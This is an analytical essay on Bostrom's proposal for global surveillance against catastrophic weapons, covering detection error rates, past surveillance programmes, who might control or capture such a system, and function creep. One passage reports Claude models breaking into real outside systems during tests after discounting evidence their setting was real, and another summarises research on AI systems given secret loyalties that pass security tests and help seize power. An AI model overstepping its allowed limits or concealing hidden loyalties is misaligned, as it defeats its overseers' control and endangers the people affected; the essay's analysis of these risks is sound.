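Any real system would make errors, and even small error rates matter a great deal when the people it is looking for are very rare. Suppose a system flags 99 percent of Bostrom's 8,000 potential destroyers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else in a world of 8 billion. It would miss 80 potential destroyers and wrongly flag about 8 million other people.

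| | Potential destroyers | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 7,920 | About 8 million |
| Not flagged | 80 | About 7.99 billion |

The system flags about 1,000 innocent people for every destroyer it finds, ten times the ratio Bostrom thought the public would accept after the loss of several cities. Destroyers are so rare that even a test that wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand produces mostly false alarms.

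The 80 people the system misses are the bigger problem if one attack is enough. It would have to catch more than 99.98 percent of the 8,000 to bring the average number of misses below one. Even with an average of one miss, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person gets through, if the misses are independent. Cutting that chance to 1 percent would require catching about 99.9999 percent.

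How much a system that stops 99 percent of attackers helps depends on how hard the weapon is to use. Suppose all 8,000 people try to use it and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding. Without surveillance, at least one success is almost certain. If surveillance stops all but 80 of them, the chance falls to about 8 percent. But if each attacker has a one-in-ten chance, 80 attackers are still almost certain to produce a success. So imperfect surveillance helps most against weapons that usually fail, and much less against the very easy ones that make Bostrom's argument most frightening.

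Bostrom's figure also counts people who are disposed to destroy but may never start building anything, and they may be most of the total. If only 80 people began preparing in a given year, a system that catches 99 percent of plotters would miss about one. It would still flag 8 million innocent people, or roughly 100,000 for each plotter it caught.

Continuous observation changes these figures because it gives the system many chances to detect the same plot. Suppose preparations take 90 days and the software has a 10 percent chance of detecting them each day. If each day's chance is independent of the others, the software would miss fewer than one plotter in 10,000, which meets the 99.98 percent standard. If preparations take only three days, it would miss 73 percent of plotters.

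Checking everyone every day also multiplies false alarms. With 8 billion people, a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per person per day would produce 8 million false alarms a day. To keep the total to 8 million a year, the software could raise only one false alarm in every 365,000 person-days.

AI could make it affordable to check the alarms. If a human officer spent ten minutes on each one, 8 million alarms a year would take fewer than 700 full-time officers, and 8 million a day would take about 240,000. A second AI system that cleared 99.9 percent of the innocent people would cut the work a thousandfold. But if it also cleared 1 percent of the real plotters by mistake, another 79 would escape. Extra checks reduce false alarms but let more plotters through, unless they use evidence that the first check didn't have.

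Automated review also can't detect a plot that looks like ordinary work. The 90-day calculation assumed that the software had a new, independent chance of catching each plotter every day. If 1 percent of plotters, or 80 people, do nothing that looks unusual, the system will miss them however long it runs. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence scientist, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though scientific reviewers later said that the genetic evidence alone couldn't prove it. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a security clearance and a legitimate reason to handle anthrax, so his hours in the lab would not have looked suspicious.

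In the five cases that Anthropic documented, the company also could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). Anthropic could block the work anyway, since losing access to a chatbot does fairly little harm to an innocent scientist. Police would have more trouble justifying an arrest on the same evidence.

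Nobody knows what share of plots a real system would catch. Engineers could measure its false alarms by trying it on ordinary people, but they have almost no examples of plots to destroy civilization to test it on. They could stage fake plots, but real plotters would study the system and change their behaviour to avoid it.

### What past surveillance achieved

Perhaps the closest thing to a test of mass surveillance against terrorism is the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records, which began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Phone companies handed over records of who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts started with a number they already suspected and followed its contacts outward for up to three steps.

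In 2013 officials credited the agency's surveillance with contributing to 54 counterterrorism successes, but only twelve involved these records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could see classified material, reviewed the twelve for its 2014 report. It found no case in which the programme had uncovered an unknown plot or made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab but wasn't planning an attack. Two of the five board members opposed ending the programme and thought their colleagues had undervalued it, for example as a way to rule out links between foreign plots and people in the United States.

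Congress replaced it in 2015 with a narrower scheme in which the companies kept the records. The board later found that the new scheme had cost $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it didn't already have. One of those leads resulted in an investigation.

Peter Bergen and colleagues at the think tank New America (2014) studied 225 people whom US prosecutors had charged with terrorism since 2001. Tips, informants and other traditional methods led to the investigation in most cases. Bulk telephone records started at most 1.8 percent of the investigations.

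These results are a good reason to distrust official claims of success, but they are weaker evidence about how well Bostrom's Panopticon would work. Telephone records can expose someone who calls a known terrorist but not someone who works alone, whereas the Panopticon would watch what people do with their hands. Conventional investigations were also already targeting jihadist plotters in the United States on an enormous scale, so the records could add little. Surveillance might add more in the case of a loner whom nobody suspects.

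Cameras are closer to what Bostrom imagines. In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) combined 76 evaluations from four decades. Most compared the change in crime after cameras were installed with the change in a similar area without them. Crime fell by about 13 percent more in areas with cameras. The effect was largest in car parks, at about 37 percent, and the researchers found no significant effect on violent crime. Schemes did better when somebody actively watched the screens, and when the cameras were combined with other measures such as better lighting or more police.

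A 13 percent reduction is far below 99.98 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Most of these cameras covered a few streets or car parks, and many worked by making thieves afraid of being caught. Fear would do nothing to stop the apocalyptic residual, so Bostrom's system would have to rely on spotting and interrupting its members. The finding about active watching gives his design some support. The result for violence is more worrying because it suggests recording people does little to stop those who aren't weighing the consequences.

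Surveillance can also detect a threat without preventing an attack, because somebody has to act on what it finds. Japanese police had many warnings about Aum Shinrikyo. In 1989 a lawyer campaigning against the cult disappeared with his wife and baby son, and investigators found a cult badge in their home. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police concentrated on a local man whose wife was among the victims. Neighbours of a cult compound complained of strange fumes that summer, and by November tests of the soil there had found a chemical that sarin leaves behind. The police were wary of moving against a religious organization. They eventually planned a raid for March 22, 1995, but the cult learned of it and attacked the Tokyo subway two days earlier.

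Defenders of the telephone programme argued that it could have located Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, while he was living in San Diego. The oversight board replied that the main failure was in sharing information. The CIA had known since early 2000 that he had a US visa but didn't put him on a watchlist until August 2001.

Failures like these are easier to study than successes, since governments often keep successes secret and nobody can be sure that a foiled plot would have worked. Bostrom's design would also avoid some of the delays by sending each alarm straight to an officer who could dispatch the police. But the officer would still have to interpret the alarm correctly, and the police would have to arrive in time. If the software, the officer and the police each succeeded 99 percent of the time, about 240 of the 8,000 would get through.

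## Who would control a global monitoring system?

Bostrom describes in detail the equipment that the officers and police in his design would use, but he doesn't settle who would employ them, and the risk of tyranny depends heavily on that choice. The system could add a great deal to that risk if it passed automatically to each new ruler of a single powerful country, but it would add little if nobody could turn it against its purpose.

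### Six possible controllers

| Controller | Who appoints the people in charge | Who can dismiss them | Who pays | How control could pass to someone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One dominant state | Its government | The same government, and voters if it is a democracy | Its taxpayers, or weaker states under pressure | An election or coup in one country |
| A coalition of states | Member governments | Member governments, if enough of them agree | Members, in agreed shares | The strongest member takes over, or members turn authoritarian |
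| An international body | Member states, by vote | Member states, by vote | Members' dues | A large payer threatens to withhold money, or a bloc wins the votes |
| Private companies under contract | Company boards | The boards, though the client can cancel the contract | The client government | A takeover, or pressure from the client |
| Several parties who must all consent | Each party chooses its own people | Each party | All of them | The parties collude, or one gains control of the rest |
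| AI systems doing most of the watching | Whoever trains and instructs the AI | Whoever can retrain it or switch it off | Whoever runs the computers | New instructions, a hidden loyalty or stolen access |

A single dominant state would be the simplest arrangement. Bostrom says it would "theoretically be satisfactory", for the purposes of his hypothesis, if one superpower could impose a scheme on the rest of the world in a dire emergency. He means only that this would stop the catastrophe, which a dictatorship could also do. Even if the superpower were a democracy, most of the people under surveillance would have no vote there. Americans, for example, make up about 4 percent of the world's population.

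A coalition would spread the power more widely. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that would share intelligence gathered with AI and require members to reject AI-powered repression. The proposal is nothing like Bostrom's Panopticon, and each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. That would protect members from one another, but the coalition couldn't force a reluctant country to watch its citizens. It would also struggle to restrain a member that turned authoritarian after installing the surveillance equipment. The European Union has a similar problem. It can suspend a member's voting rights only after all the other members agree that the country has seriously breached the union's values, and for years Hungary and Poland each promised to protect the other.

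The head of an international body would depend on the states that vote and pay. In 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, wanted to remove the organisation's director, José Bustani. Member states had unanimously re-elected him two years earlier, but they dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. By Bostrom's figures, his system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly 300 times the regular budget of the United Nations, so a large contributor could withhold far more money.

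Companies would probably build much of the system, no matter who controlled it. A government could cancel a company's contract, but that would be a weak threat if no other company could do the work. Amodei points out that companies such as the East India Company have sometimes captured states or behaved like states themselves.

Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. This safeguard might not last, and it would fail from the start if one government chose all the parties. A single party could also block the response to a real attack when only hours remained to stop it.

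AI could do most of the watching under any of these arrangements. It would still need a human controller, at least at first, but that controller would need far fewer people to carry out orders.

### Why watchers are hard to remove

Any powerful official may try to stay in office, but people who run a surveillance system can also see attempts to remove them coming. Bostrom notes that the operators of his Panopticon wouldn't need to break encryption, because they could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. They could therefore read a judge's draft ruling against the system or a rival's campaign plans. They could also listen to a reporter meeting a source, and search each of these people's lives for something embarrassing.

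J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years under eight presidents, and kept confidential files on politicians. Any of those presidents could have dismissed him. Richard Nixon met him in 1971 intending to ask for his resignation, but Hoover stayed until his own death the following year. Historians can't say exactly how much the files helped him keep his job, since he was also popular and politically skilled. But he had only a tiny part of the information that ubiquitous surveillance would collect.

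A government could exempt judges, reporters and politicians from monitoring. But then attackers could try to join an exempt group, and somebody would have to decide who counted as a reporter. Huemer instead wants government officials watched especially closely. The extra monitoring would help only if the people watching the officials didn't also work for them.

### Routes of capture

A coup is the most visible way to seize a monitoring system, and the people who run it are well placed to attempt one. In August 1991 the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, helped lead a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Bostrom notes that the plotters at one point held all three of the country's "nuclear briefcases". The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

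An elected leader may be able to capture a monitoring system without anyone disobeying orders. Hitler became chancellor legally in January 1933, after the Nazis had become the largest party in parliament. His ally Hermann Göring took charge of the police in Prussia, the largest German state, and within three months had turned their political branch into the Gestapo. Police in a democracy are supposed to obey whoever wins, so a normal transfer of power would also give the surveillance system to a winner who didn't intend to hold another free election.

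Gradual drift would be harder to notice than a seizure of power. Officials might slowly widen the list of prohibited acts, or promote colleagues who raise fewer objections. Bostrom thinks a global institution might be more prone to drift than a national government because it would be further removed from the people it governed. Each decision might look too minor to justify shutting the system down, especially if people believed it was preventing the end of the world.

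Insiders can also take control while the official leaders stay in place. In Peru in the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos ran the intelligence service from behind the scenes and bribed judges, legislators and the owners of television channels. He filmed many of the payments, which gave him a hold over the recipients. In September 2000 a small cable channel whose owners he hadn't bribed broadcast one of the films, and President Alberto Fujimori fled the country about two months later. Under ubiquitous surveillance, Montesinos might have spotted the leak before the broadcast.

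These examples show several ways captors can take over security services, but they don't show that the result would be permanent. Fujimori's government fell, and the Soviet plotters went to prison. In both cases, the captors couldn't control enough of the people they depended on.

### Coups without accomplices

Advanced AI could make rulers less dependent on other people's cooperation. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that one person or a very small group might use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse an order, stall or warn somebody. If AI systems loyal only to the leader did these jobs, the leader would no longer need to persuade soldiers and officials.

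The three researchers describe two other dangers. Someone developing an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, so that it passed its security tests and later helped that person take power. Leaders of an AI project or a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers. Either method could be used to capture a monitoring system. Its official owner might believe it was working normally while it hid one group's plans and reported everyone else's.

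The number of people who could refuse an order might be very small. If AI kept false alarms to 8 million a year, checking them would take about 700 officers, or about one for every 11 million people in the world. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 people. Bostrom's system would also need technicians and police, so its whole staff would be far larger than 700. But replacing them with AI and robots would leave fewer people who might object.

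Human staff are an unreliable safeguard, since soldiers and police have often obeyed terrible orders and also commit abuses of their own. An AI system trained to follow the law might refuse an illegal order more consistently than a frightened officer would, but that would depend on who trained it and whether anyone else could check it. Davidson and his colleagues therefore recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the most capable systems among several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Their argument is a forecast, since nobody has yet used AI to carry out a coup in this way.

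AIs running the system might also pursue their own aims or misjudge what they were allowed to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. The incidents are evidence of bad judgment about limits rather than a wish for power. Similar mistakes could do much more harm if the models could send police to people's homes.

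### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also refuse some uses of it, as Anthropic did in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

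On February 24 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a risk to the military supply chain. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth formally labelled it a supply-chain risk on March 3.

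The government's main argument was about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and said these decisions belonged to the president and the American people rather than "unelected tech executives". One of his deputies, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the government's position by arguing that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

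This argument has some merit for a global monitoring system, because a company that could switch the system off at will would be an unelected controller. But the argument relies on elections, courts and legislatures to restrain the government, and all three might fail to restrain a captured government.

Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish a critic. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down Claude once it was running on Pentagon systems.

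On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the law in that case didn't require a bad motive. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also thought the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

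Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

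Whatever the courts decide, the dispute shows that a supplier's refusal may achieve little. Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Hegseth told the company's representatives that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A government can switch to one of those suppliers unless they all refuse too.

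A contract that permits all lawful uses would allow mass surveillance if a later government persuaded the legislature to legalize it. The Pentagon's demand for that wording isn't evidence that it planned to watch Americans en masse.

### Amodei's proposed limits

Amodei argued for stronger laws in both of his 2026 essays. In the January essay, where he warned of a "disturbed loner" with a virus, he also called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He said he would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

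The June essay is more specific. Amodei wants to ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and put those used abroad under the oversight of courts, legislatures and senior officers. A court or legal panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to seek legitimate authority instead of blindly obeying orders. He would also stop the government from buying Americans' data from private companies and analysing it in bulk, which current law allows. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's.

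He is an interested party. Anthropic sells AI to governments, and it was fighting the Pentagon over such limits when he published the June essay. It could also benefit from some of his other proposals, such as tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But he accepts that companies need limits too, and doubts that either companies or governments alone can be trusted with such powerful AI.

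His proposals would be most useful before anyone built a system of ubiquitous surveillance. A court with an off switch could provide some of the check once provided by soldiers who might refuse an order, but a government that could watch the judges might be able to intimidate them. Closing the loophole for purchased data wouldn't stop a legislature from requiring everyone to wear one of Bostrom's tags.

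To reduce the danger from biological weapons, Amodei proposes independent tests of powerful AI models and would let the government block those that fail. Inspectors would examine AI companies rather than people's homes. Because this would give officials a new power over those companies, he wants to limit that power to four kinds of risk and add protections against political favouritism.

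## Do surveillance powers stay within the purpose they were created for?

Amodei's four kinds of risk and Bostrom's 99 percent test both depend on officials using a new power only for its stated purpose. Governments have made similar commitments about many smaller powers, and there are good records of how officials went on to use some of them.

Function creep is the spread of data or powers to uses beyond the one that justified them. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) defines it more strictly, as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like slightly more of the same, but the system ends up doing a different job without anyone having had a chance to debate the change. If a parliament debates a new use in public and votes for it, people may dislike the result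 just as much, but it is an open extension of the power because opponents had a chance to stop it.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of surveillance systems, so people should expect function creep rather than treat it as an exception.

### Why the next use is cheap

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh uses invented numbers to show how a limited system can lead to a broad one even if nobody changes their mind about privacy. Suppose 20 percent of voters want no street cameras. Another 20 percent want cameras only if the police soon erase the recordings and don't use face recognition. The other 60 percent want cameras with face recognition and permanent archives. Suppose also that 30 percent of each pro-camera group would vote no because of the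 cost.

A proposal for the full system gets 42 percent of the vote and fails. A proposal for limited cameras passes with 56 percent, because both pro-camera groups support it. Once the cameras are up, cost is no longer an objection, and the full system passes with 60 percent. The voters who wanted limited cameras have helped bring about the result they like least. Volokh says different preferences would give a different result. He also mentions that a constitutional barrier, or cameras that don't work with face recognition software, could prevent the slide.

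New uses also tend to have organized supporters. A police force that wants to solve a case knows what it would gain from a database, while the people in the database each lose a little and may never find out. Objectors also have to defeat every proposed new use. If they had a 90 percent chance of defeating each of 20 proposals, they would defeat all 20 only about 12 percent of the time. A legislature could later repeal the uses that passed, but in Volokh's example a repeal would fail because the cameras are already paid for.

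### Secret searches in the United States

The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, lets federal agents search a home secretly and tell the occupant weeks later. Congress had dropped the same power from a bill in 2000. After the attacks, officials presented it as vital for stopping terrorists, but the act allowed its use for any federal crime. *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014) quotes Jerrold Nadler, whose congressional district included the World Trade Center, asking what searches "in all criminal investigations" had to do with terrorism.

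Courts issued about 174 of these delayed-notice warrants in 2006 and 5,601 in 2012. Roughly three quarters concerned drugs, and terrorism accounted for under 1 percent in most years. The digital rights group EFF counted 51 terrorism cases among 11,129 requests in 2013, though the 11,129 seems to include requests to extend earlier warrants. Agents' requests later fell from 19,666 in the year covered by the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2021* to 16,987 in the year covered by the *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Judges refused only 73 of those 16,987 requests, and 72 percent of the warrants still concerned drugs.

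The increase is weaker evidence than it looks. The Volokh Conspiracy law blog post *Why the EFF -- and then others -- probably misunderstood the numbers* argues that the totals combine warrants for secret home searches with warrants for emails, GPS trackers and phone locations. Investigators used to collect much of that information without a warrant, so part of the increase may reflect better protection of privacy. Witmer-Rich agrees that these figures don't show how often agents secretly enter homes. But every warrant in the count lets agents delay telling someone about a search, and very few of these warrants concern terrorism.

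The law allowed the wider use from the start, and critics pointed that out, so it isn't quite function creep in Koops's sense. Officials had argued for the power using the most frightening case they could find, and Congress then passed a law that covered all the other cases too.

### British councils

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 was similarly loose, allowing local councils to watch people covertly to prevent or detect crime. In February 2008 Poole Borough Council began three weeks of surveillance of Jenny Paton and her family because it suspected she had lied about living in a school's catchment area. According to Panopticon's *Landmark IPT Decision on Local Authority’s Use of RIPA*, the council followed the family and their car and examined their rubbish. It told Paton only after the operation had ended.

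In 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance, ruled that checking a school application was not a proper purpose under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act. Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case* reported that Poole council apologized and stopped using the Act for school places. Since 2012, councils in England and Wales have needed a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance, and can mostly use it only for offences that carry at least six months in prison.

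Tighter rules help only if officials follow them. In *X v. Local Authority* (2008), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal described a council that hid a camera on a communal balcony for 28 days in an unsuccessful attempt to find out whose dog was fouling it. The council hadn't sought authorization under the Act.

### Contact tracing during the pandemic

Singapore's government promised that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to contain Covid-19. In January 2021 it disclosed that police had already requested the data for a murder investigation. They used their ordinary powers to demand evidence, which the promise hadn't changed. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told parliament that the request was useless because the suspect didn't have the app on his phone.

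After a public outcry, parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime. Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) lists murder, rape and drug trafficking among them. The law broke the original promise, but it set a limit that the government could extend only through parliament. In April 2022 the minister for home affairs said that police had made no further requests. His ministry oversees the police, so his statement isn't independent evidence, but it suggests that creep can stop.

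In Germany, police in Mainz illegally obtained contact-tracing data. A man fell outside a restaurant in November 2021 and later died, and detectives looking for witnesses wanted data from the Luca app, which had recorded who was there. At their request, the local health office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant to get the guests' details (Murphy, 2022, *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). Police used the data of 21 people, and prosecutors later apologized to them. 9to5Mac (2022) pointed out that Apple and Google's contact-tracing system couldn't have been misused this way because it didn't track anyone's location.

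In the Chinese province of Henan, residents needed a green health code on their phones to move around freely. In 2022, four rural banks there froze their customers' deposits. When people began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest, their codes turned red. An official investigation found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 customers. According to the South China Morning Post, 446 of them had reached the city and 871 were unable to travel there.

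Turning the bank depositors' health codes red took very few people. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that two officials made the decision and asked two colleagues and a manager at a data company to carry it out. One of the two officials, Feng Xianbin, worked for both the city's epidemic control centre and the Communist Party body responsible for law and order. The authorities punished five people in June, but more depositors reported red codes in early July, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). Many said their codes turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline.

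Of all these systems, the health code was closest to Bostrom's Panopticon, because it could stop people as well as record them. Officials turned it against peaceful protesters about two years after its introduction. But the abuse was local, the state itself condemned it, and the country was already authoritarian, so it is weaker evidence of what a democracy would do.

### Plate readers and pooled records in the United States

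Police in the United States use roadside cameras that record the licence plates of passing cars, mainly to find stolen vehicles and suspects. According to Ludwig (2026), the largest supplier, Flock Safety, has contracts with roughly 5,000 police departments and reportedly collects more than 20 billion data points a month. That is over 80 a month for every licensed driver in the country. Ludwig also reports that federal immigration police have used the data to arrest people, despite assurances that this wouldn't happen.

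Many police departments let Flock's system compare every plate with FBI lists, so no local officer has to run a search. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) found that one of those lists is used to target immigrants for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A town that accepted the FBI's lists to find stolen cars may therefore be helping ICE find immigrants without having voted to do so.

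By July 2026, at least 82 places had cancelled their contracts or taken down their cameras, which is a real check but a small one compared with 5,000 departments. Courts have so far given residents only limited help. Farivar (2026), in *Angry Norfolk residents lose lawsuit to stop Flock license plate scanners*, reported that a federal judge ruled in January that nearly 200 cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, were constitutional. According to Carscoops, the judge also warned that wider surveillance could lead to a different result.

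In June the Supreme Court ruled that constitutional limits on searches apply to "geofence" warrants, which give police the phone data of everyone near a certain place. That decision may help opponents of plate readers. In November the Institute for Justice, the law firm behind the Norfolk case, asked a federal appeals court to rule that using plate readers to track people is also a search.

The federal government has also pooled records that people gave it to pay tax, get medical care or get help buying food. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share data more freely, saying this would reduce waste and fraud. In April the Internal Revenue Service agreed to help ICE find people. In May a judge refused to block the agreement because, as written, it covered only criminal investigations, for which tax law allows some sharing. ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million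 people and received about 47,000. In November another judge halted the sharing after finding that it probably broke the law.

Court rulings on other records were mixed. In August 2025 one judge stopped ICE from using data on people in 20 states who were enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In December he allowed it to use basic details such as addresses, but not medical records. Another judge stopped the government from forcing 21 states to hand over data on people who received food aid. The rulings seem to have depended heavily on whether a specific law protected the records. Courts could enforce limits written into law, but they didn't stop every use that people might have objected to when they gave up the information.

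### Powers that stayed narrow

Most of these cases are well known because they became scandals, so they can't show how often surveillance powers spread beyond their original purpose. Nobody has a complete list of powers from which to calculate a rate, and a database that officials use only as intended rarely makes the news. There is also a bias in the other direction, because misuse that nobody discovers is never counted. The American warrant figures partly avoid both problems because Congress required courts to report them every year, whether or not anyone complained.

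Germany's restriction on motorway toll data is one example of a limit that held under pressure. The toll system records where lorries travel to charge them, and the law bars anyone from using or seizing the data for another purpose. For several years a man shot at vehicles on German motorways, and federal police couldn't use the toll records to find him. They installed their own plate readers along the likely routes and arrested a lorry driver in June 2013. Some politicians then wanted to open the toll records to detectives, but the ban survived.

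The worldwide network that monitors for nuclear tests stayed narrow for a different reason. Its stations measure vibrations, underwater and low-frequency sound, and radioactivity, so the network can't identify a protester, no matter who controls it. Since 2006 its operators have also sent data to tsunami warning centres, but member states agreed to this openly, and the new use threatened nobody's privacy.

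A law that blocks other uses seems to help, and Singapore's first promise lacked one. Such a law isn't always enough, because the police and health office in Mainz together broke the law on contact tracing. Equipment that can't collect data people would be tempted to misuse is safer, as the nuclear network and the Apple and Google system show. These are only a few examples, and there are probably counterexamples.

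### Who would hold Bostrom's line?

Bostrom's limit is looser than it sounds. Almost everyone strongly opposes murder and child abuse, so a system that followed his 99 percent test could fight many ordinary crimes from its first day. The test also depends on how people describe an act. Nearly everyone opposes terrorism, but people disagree about which groups are terrorists, and a government could widen the system's reach by calling its opponents terrorists.

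The Panopticon's managers would be strongly tempted to find other uses for it to justify their budget. On the earlier figures of $1.1 trillion and perhaps 80 plotters a year, the system would cost about $14 billion per plotter, and in many years it might not foil a single attack. Its owners would need little more than new software to look for drugs or illegal immigrants, whereas Volokh's voters had to pay for cameras before they could get face recognition.

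The public might also find it hard to tell that the surveillance had grown beyond its original purpose. The list of prohibited acts could be public, but the software would also need a list of warning signs, because it has to act before the crime. Its operators would have to keep the second list secret from plotters, and therefore from nearly everyone else. They could add attendance at certain meetings to it without changing the public rules, which would be creep in Koops's sense.

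Past victims often found out what had been done to them. Poole told Paton, and the bank customers could see their own red codes. Someone questioned by one of Bostrom's officers would know they had been questioned but not what had prompted it. Yearly statistics could help if they separated different kinds of cases. The American reports no longer showed how often agents secretly entered homes once the totals included many other kinds of warrant. A report that counted every intervention as "suspected mass-casualty preparation" would be even less useful.

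The spread of surveillance powers into ordinary policing matters for existential risk mainly because it gets officials used to ignoring the original limit and gives more agencies a reason to keep the system running. The spread itself would still be far from tyranny. Many people would welcome a system that caught more murderers, and most of the cases above harmed some people without threatening democracy.

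Bostrom's reason for watching everyone is to protect people against inventions that nobody has thought of yet. That requires cameras and microphones that can pick up almost anything, and a later government could easily use them for other purposes. Narrower equipment, such as a sensor that detects only smallpox, couldn't be turned against a protest, but it would also miss a new kind of weapon.

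## What happens when records outlive the government that collected them?

A government can keep every promise it makes about its records and still lose control of them. An occupying army or a new regime takes over the files, the equipment and usually the staff. The new rulers can repeal or ignore the laws that limited how officials used the files. In cases of function creep, where a government starts using records for new purposes, voters and courts can at least try to hold the people who made the promises to them. New rulers may also gain information they could not have collected themselves, because people answered honestly when they had no reason to fear answering.

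### The Dutch population register

Dutch municipalities had kept registers of their residents since 1850, and in 1938 they began using a separate card for each person. Residents had to report changes such as a new address, and the cards also recorded each person's religious community. The officials behind the system had peaceful aims. H. W. Methorst, head of the national statistical office, wrote in 1938 that following each person "from cradle to grave" would simplify local administration and help social research (quoted in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, Seltzer and Anderson's 2001 survey of how governments have misused population data). Methorst and a colleague, Jacob Lentz, had already described the system to German statisticians in *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (1936).

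Lentz headed the inspectorate of population registers when Germany invaded in May 1940, and he kept his job. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009) reports that the Germans first wanted to compile a list of Jews from the existing cards, but that Lentz advised against it. The cards showed who belonged to a Jewish congregation, but the Nazis defined Jews by their grandparents, and tracing everyone's ancestry would have taken years. In January 1941 the Germans instead ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and Lentz wrote the instructions.

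Very few people refused to register. Many assumed that officials could find the information anyway in government or synagogue records. Lentz's office checked the forms and sent corrections to 324 of the 526 municipalities that had submitted them, most often because the mayor's initials were missing. About 160,800 people registered, and the Nazis classed 140,000 of them as full Jews.

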